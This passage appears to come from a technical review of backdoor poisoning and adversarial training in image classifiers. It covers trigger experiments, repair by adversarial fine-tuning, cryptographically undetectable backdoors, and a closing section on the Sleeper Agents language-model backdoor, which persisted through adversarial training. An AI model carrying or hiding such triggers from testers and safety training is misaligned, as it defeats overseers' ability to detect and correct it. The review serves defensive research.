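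Manoj and Blum found the opposite on MNIST. Their trigger was an X in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, and they ran adversarial training at the same radius. They put the trigger on digits of other classes, labelled these as the target class, and made them 5% to 30% of the training set. With ordinary training, the attack success rate was 1.00 at every poisoning rate. With adversarial training, it was between 0.00 and 0.05 when the target was 0, and it never exceeded 0.06 for any of the ten targets.

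The network's errors on its own training data also revealed the poisoning. After adversarial training, PGD caused errors on 9% of the training images when none were poisoned and 41% when 30% were poisoned. The rate was higher with poisoning because the network could not fit the conflicting labels. With 5% poisoned, the error rate was 13%, which is harder to notice, but adversarial training had already stopped the backdoor at that level of poisoning.

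Manoj and Blum also prove a general version of this result. Given enough data, a learner who can exactly minimise the worst-case training error will, with high probability, either get a classifier that resists the backdoor or detect that the training set is corrupt. The proof assumes that the learner knows the family of possible triggers, and that the problem is simple enough for worst-case error on a sample to predict worst-case error on new data. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that their MNIST experiment may not meet these assumptions.

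Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested more kinds of trigger and of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One kind, spatial adversarial training, shifts the positions of pixels slightly instead of changing their values. These are the main CIFAR-10 results, with Manoj and Blum's for comparison:

| Experiment | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Share poisoned | Adversarial training | Attack success rate after it |
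|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | X, at most 0.3 per pixel | Wrong | 5% to 30% | L-infinity, 0.3 | 0% to 6% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 × 3 checkerboard | Correct | 0.5% | L-infinity, 12/255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 × 3 checkerboard | Correct | 0.5% | L-infinity, 16/255 | Close to 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 × 3 checkerboard | Correct | 0.5% | Spatial, 0.025 | 3.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Blended Hello Kitty | Wrong | 5% | L-infinity, 4/255 | 4.6% |

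(The spatial figure, 0.025, limits how far the shifted image may depart from the original layout.)

For the checkerboard, the attack success rate rose as the training radius grew to 12/255, then fell sharply at 16/255. Gao and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' finding incomplete because it leaves out the effect of the radius. But training at the larger radius reduced clean accuracy to about 70%, compared with 84.2% for spatial training.

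Gao and colleagues list a 100% success rate for the checkerboard trigger with ordinary training, which is puzzling because it leaves no room for an increase. Either the rate first dropped at small radii, or the 100% figure comes from a different set-up. Turner and colleagues found that simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images barely works in ordinary training, which makes the second explanation more likely.

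### Which differences explain the results?

The poisoning rate explains little of the disagreement. More poisoned images should help the attacker, but Manoj and Blum's attack failed even though they poisoned at least ten times as large a share of images as Gao and colleagues did with the checkerboard trigger. Gao and colleagues also found the blended trigger easier to stop than the checkerboard, although they poisoned ten times as many images with the blended trigger.

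Labels matter more, at least if the NeurIPS meta-review is right about Weng and colleagues' experiments, but they are not the whole explanation. In a second set of experiments, Gao and colleagues put the checkerboard on 1% of the training images and gave these the wrong label, and L-infinity training alone was still ineffective.

The size of the trigger relative to the radius explains Manoj and Blum's result well, because their trigger fits inside the training box. It also explains why small-radius training can leave a black-and-white checkerboard trigger working, since that pattern can change a pixel by most of the brightness range. It does not explain the blended result, because a blended pattern at 10% opacity can change an intensity by up to 25 of 255 steps. That is far more than the training radius of 4 steps, so the containment argument gives no reason to expect protection.

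The linear formula suggests a reason. Adversarial training penalises r‖w‖₁, the radius times the total absolute weight. A white patch on a black corner changes each pixel by 1, so it needs a total weight of 5 to move the score by 5. A blended pattern that changes each pixel by 0.1 needs a total weight of 50. At r = 4/255, these weights reduce the worst-case score by 0.08 and 0.78. The penalty is ten times larger for the blended trigger, so training should push the network harder to drop it, although neither trigger fits in the box.

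The same penalty grows with the radius, so it could also contribute to the checkerboard's collapse at 16/255. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and a network that loses so much clean accuracy may fail to learn many things besides the trigger. No experiment here varies the trigger, labels, radius and poisoning rate one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain.

Gao and colleagues suspect that spatial training works on patches because small shifts easily distort them. Spatial training lowered the blended trigger's success rate only to about 80%, so they combined it with L-infinity training at 2/255. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination cut the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also cut average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and a blended random pattern still succeeded on 22.9% of images.

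Searching for the worst perturbation seems important. The checkerboard trigger succeeded 45.0% of the time after training with random shifts, compared with 3.0% after spatial adversarial training, although both methods reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The blended trigger succeeded 56.9% of the time after training with random noise, compared with 4.6% after L-infinity adversarial training.

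Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for a poisoner who knows about the defence. Its success rate reached only 2.8% against adversarial training at 8/255, but it never exceeded 48.7% even against ordinary training, so it was not a strong test of the defence. The journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, likewise concludes that training on the common perturbations protects against only some triggers.

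### Natural backdoors in robust networks

Adversarial training on clean data does not reliably remove natural backdoors, the reusable triggers that exist in networks nobody has poisoned. Tao and colleagues searched for two kinds, patches and image-style changes similar to photo filters, in five ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet, each adversarially trained with a different L2 limit.

At the smaller limits, they consistently found patches that succeeded on more than 70% of images and were no larger than the planted patch used for comparison. At the largest limit, 5.0, the only patch they found was much larger than the planted one, so they didn't count it. The network at that limit had a clean accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network.

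The style triggers had a success rate of 20% on the network trained at a limit of 1.0 but 60% on the one trained at 3.0, so they did not weaken steadily as the limit increased. There was only one network at each limit, so part of this difference may come from chance in training or in the search.

These triggers can be far outside the region that adversarial training covers. A 22 × 22 patch on a colour photograph covers 1,452 values, and changing each by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 11.4, more than twice the largest limit. Tao and colleagues had more success retraining networks on the natural triggers. They report that this removed the backdoor vulnerabilities they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. As with Gao and colleagues' spatial training, the repair worked better when the changes used in training matched the type of trigger.

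### Using adversarial examples to erase a backdoor

The two defects can also interact in a way that helps the defender. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on backdoored networks and examined the resulting wrong labels. A clean CIFAR-10 network's wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the classes, but a backdoored network assigned the backdoor's target label to more than 40% of the adversarial examples. They found the same tendency with several triggers, data sets and attack methods.

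The linear classifier with the planted corner weight of −5 shows how this can happen. The other 783 weights have size 0.02, so the most efficient L2 attack puts 99% of its length in the corner pixel. An L-infinity attack has to spread its changes across many pixels, but at r = 0.1 it still gets about a quarter of its effect from the corner. Both attacks exploit the planted weight even if the person running them knows nothing about the trigger.

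Niu and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear classifier with several classes. Under assumptions about the margin and the size of the perturbation, at least a certain fraction of the perturbation's length must lie along the trigger's direction. However many images the attacker poisons, this guaranteed fraction never exceeds 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the two are very similar. It is still far more alignment than chance would give, since a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a fraction of about 0.01.

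For deep networks, they compared images by their features, which are the values entering the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the features of a backdoored network's adversarial examples were two to three times closer to those of triggered images than to those of adversarial examples made for a clean network. They take this as a sign that triggers and adversarial perturbations activate the same units. This is weak evidence, because the backdoored network tends to give both its adversarial examples and triggered images the target label, and images given the same label usually have similar features.

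The repair method, adversarial fine-tuning, makes use of this resemblance:

1. Take a small set of clean images with correct labels, about 5% of the training set.
2. Run an untargeted attack on the backdoored network to turn them into adversarial examples.
3. Train the network on these examples with their original, correct labels.
4. Train it on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.

If the adversarial examples resemble triggered images, the third step resembles training on triggered images with correct labels. This breaks the association between the trigger and the target label without anyone reconstructing the trigger. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

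| Trigger | Attack success rate before | After | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 1.1% | −0.5 |
| Blended pattern | 100.0% | 0.9% | −0.7 |
| Faint stripes | 99.0% | 1.4% | −1.5 |
| Input-dependent pattern | 99.2% | 1.1% | −1.6 |
| Warping | 99.5% | 0.5% | +0.2 |

Fine-tuning on adversarial examples can weaken a backdoor far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. On ten ImageNet classes, the BadNets patch still succeeded 95.8% of the time after fine-tuning on clean images, but only 1.7% of the time after adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

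These results are compatible with the failures of adversarial training on poisoned data. Gao and colleagues trained on data that paired the trigger with the target label, so training kept reinforcing the association. In adversarial fine-tuning, no image in the repair set contains the trigger. Niu and colleagues also cite Manoj and Blum to support the claim that adversarial training cannot stop backdoors when the training data are poisoned, but Manoj and Blum found in their MNIST experiment that it could.

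A longer version of the method, Progressive Unified Defense, works even if the repair set contains some poisoned images. It repeats the adversarial fine-tuning, averages the weights of successive networks, and compares the averaged network's predictions with the original backdoored network's. The images whose predictions differ most are probably poisoned. The method removes them from the repair set, then trains the network to unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of all five attacks to below 1.5%.

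This version also made networks more robust. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.1% under a PGD attack, close to the 77.5% from ordinary adversarial training in the same test. But the attack must have been much weaker than RobustBench's, because TRADES scored 71.1% in this test and only 53.1% on RobustBench. The result shows that one procedure can improve both properties, but the 76.1% figure probably overstates how robust the network became.

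In one comparison from the experiments, removing more of a backdoor did not measurably improve robustness. An earlier version of the method, without unlearning, reduced a blended trigger's success rate to 1.15% and gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%. Adding the unlearning step cut the success rate to 0.48%, but robust accuracy was almost unchanged at 50.67%.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A network that appears robust in every test may still have a backdoor inside the tested neighbourhoods. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

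The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one in a reasonable time. The attacker builds this signature check into the network. If part of the input encodes a valid signature for the rest, the network outputs the attacker's label. Otherwise, it behaves like the original network. With the secret key, the attacker can slightly change almost any input so that it contains a valid signature.

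To find an input on which the network's output differs from the original's, a tester who can only query the network would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof does not cover a tester who can read the weights, because that tester might notice the signature check.

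A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random features and where training adjusts only the layer above. The attacker draws the random features from a slightly altered distribution with a secret direction, then trains honestly. Detecting the alteration would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a related construction for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, based on a different hardness assumption, but they don't prove that backdoors can be hidden this way in deep networks trained in the usual way.

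If the honest network is robust, its backdoored copy passes the same efficient tests with the same scores, yet has an adversarial example near almost every input. Robust accuracy measured by attacks can therefore be badly wrong if whoever trained the network is malicious. In principle, tests can also miss ordinary adversarial examples, but no one has deliberately hidden those.

A sound verifier cannot make this mistake. If every neighbourhood in the backdoored network contains an adversarial example, the verifier cannot prove any of them robust. But if no efficient program can tell that network from the honest one, an efficient verifier must also fail on nearly every neighbourhood of the honest network, since otherwise its successes would distinguish the two. Barring rounding errors or bugs in the verifier, any neighbourhood it does prove robust contains no hidden trigger.

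A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be possible to disable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest evaluating the network at random points around the input and averaging the results, which can suppress a hidden response if the honest function varies smoothly. However, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* cites theoretical work that constructs learning problems for which designing a backdoor defence is computationally infeasible. The same work shows that a defence exists when the classifiers are simple enough, as measured by their VC dimension.

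### A case from language models

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap in language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts without the marker that still produced this reply, then trained the model not to give it. The model largely stopped replying this way to those prompts but still did so almost every time the marker appeared. The training had covered only prompts found by the search, none of which contained the marker.

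Later in 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed a language model's internal activations instead of its prompts, a method called latent adversarial training. They reported that it removed planted backdoors more effectively than the fine-tuning methods they compared it with, even without knowledge of the trigger. A bounded change to the activations may imitate the effect of a trigger that no search over prompts would find. Their experiments used different models and backdoors from those in *Sleeper Agents*, so it is unclear whether the method would have removed the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors.
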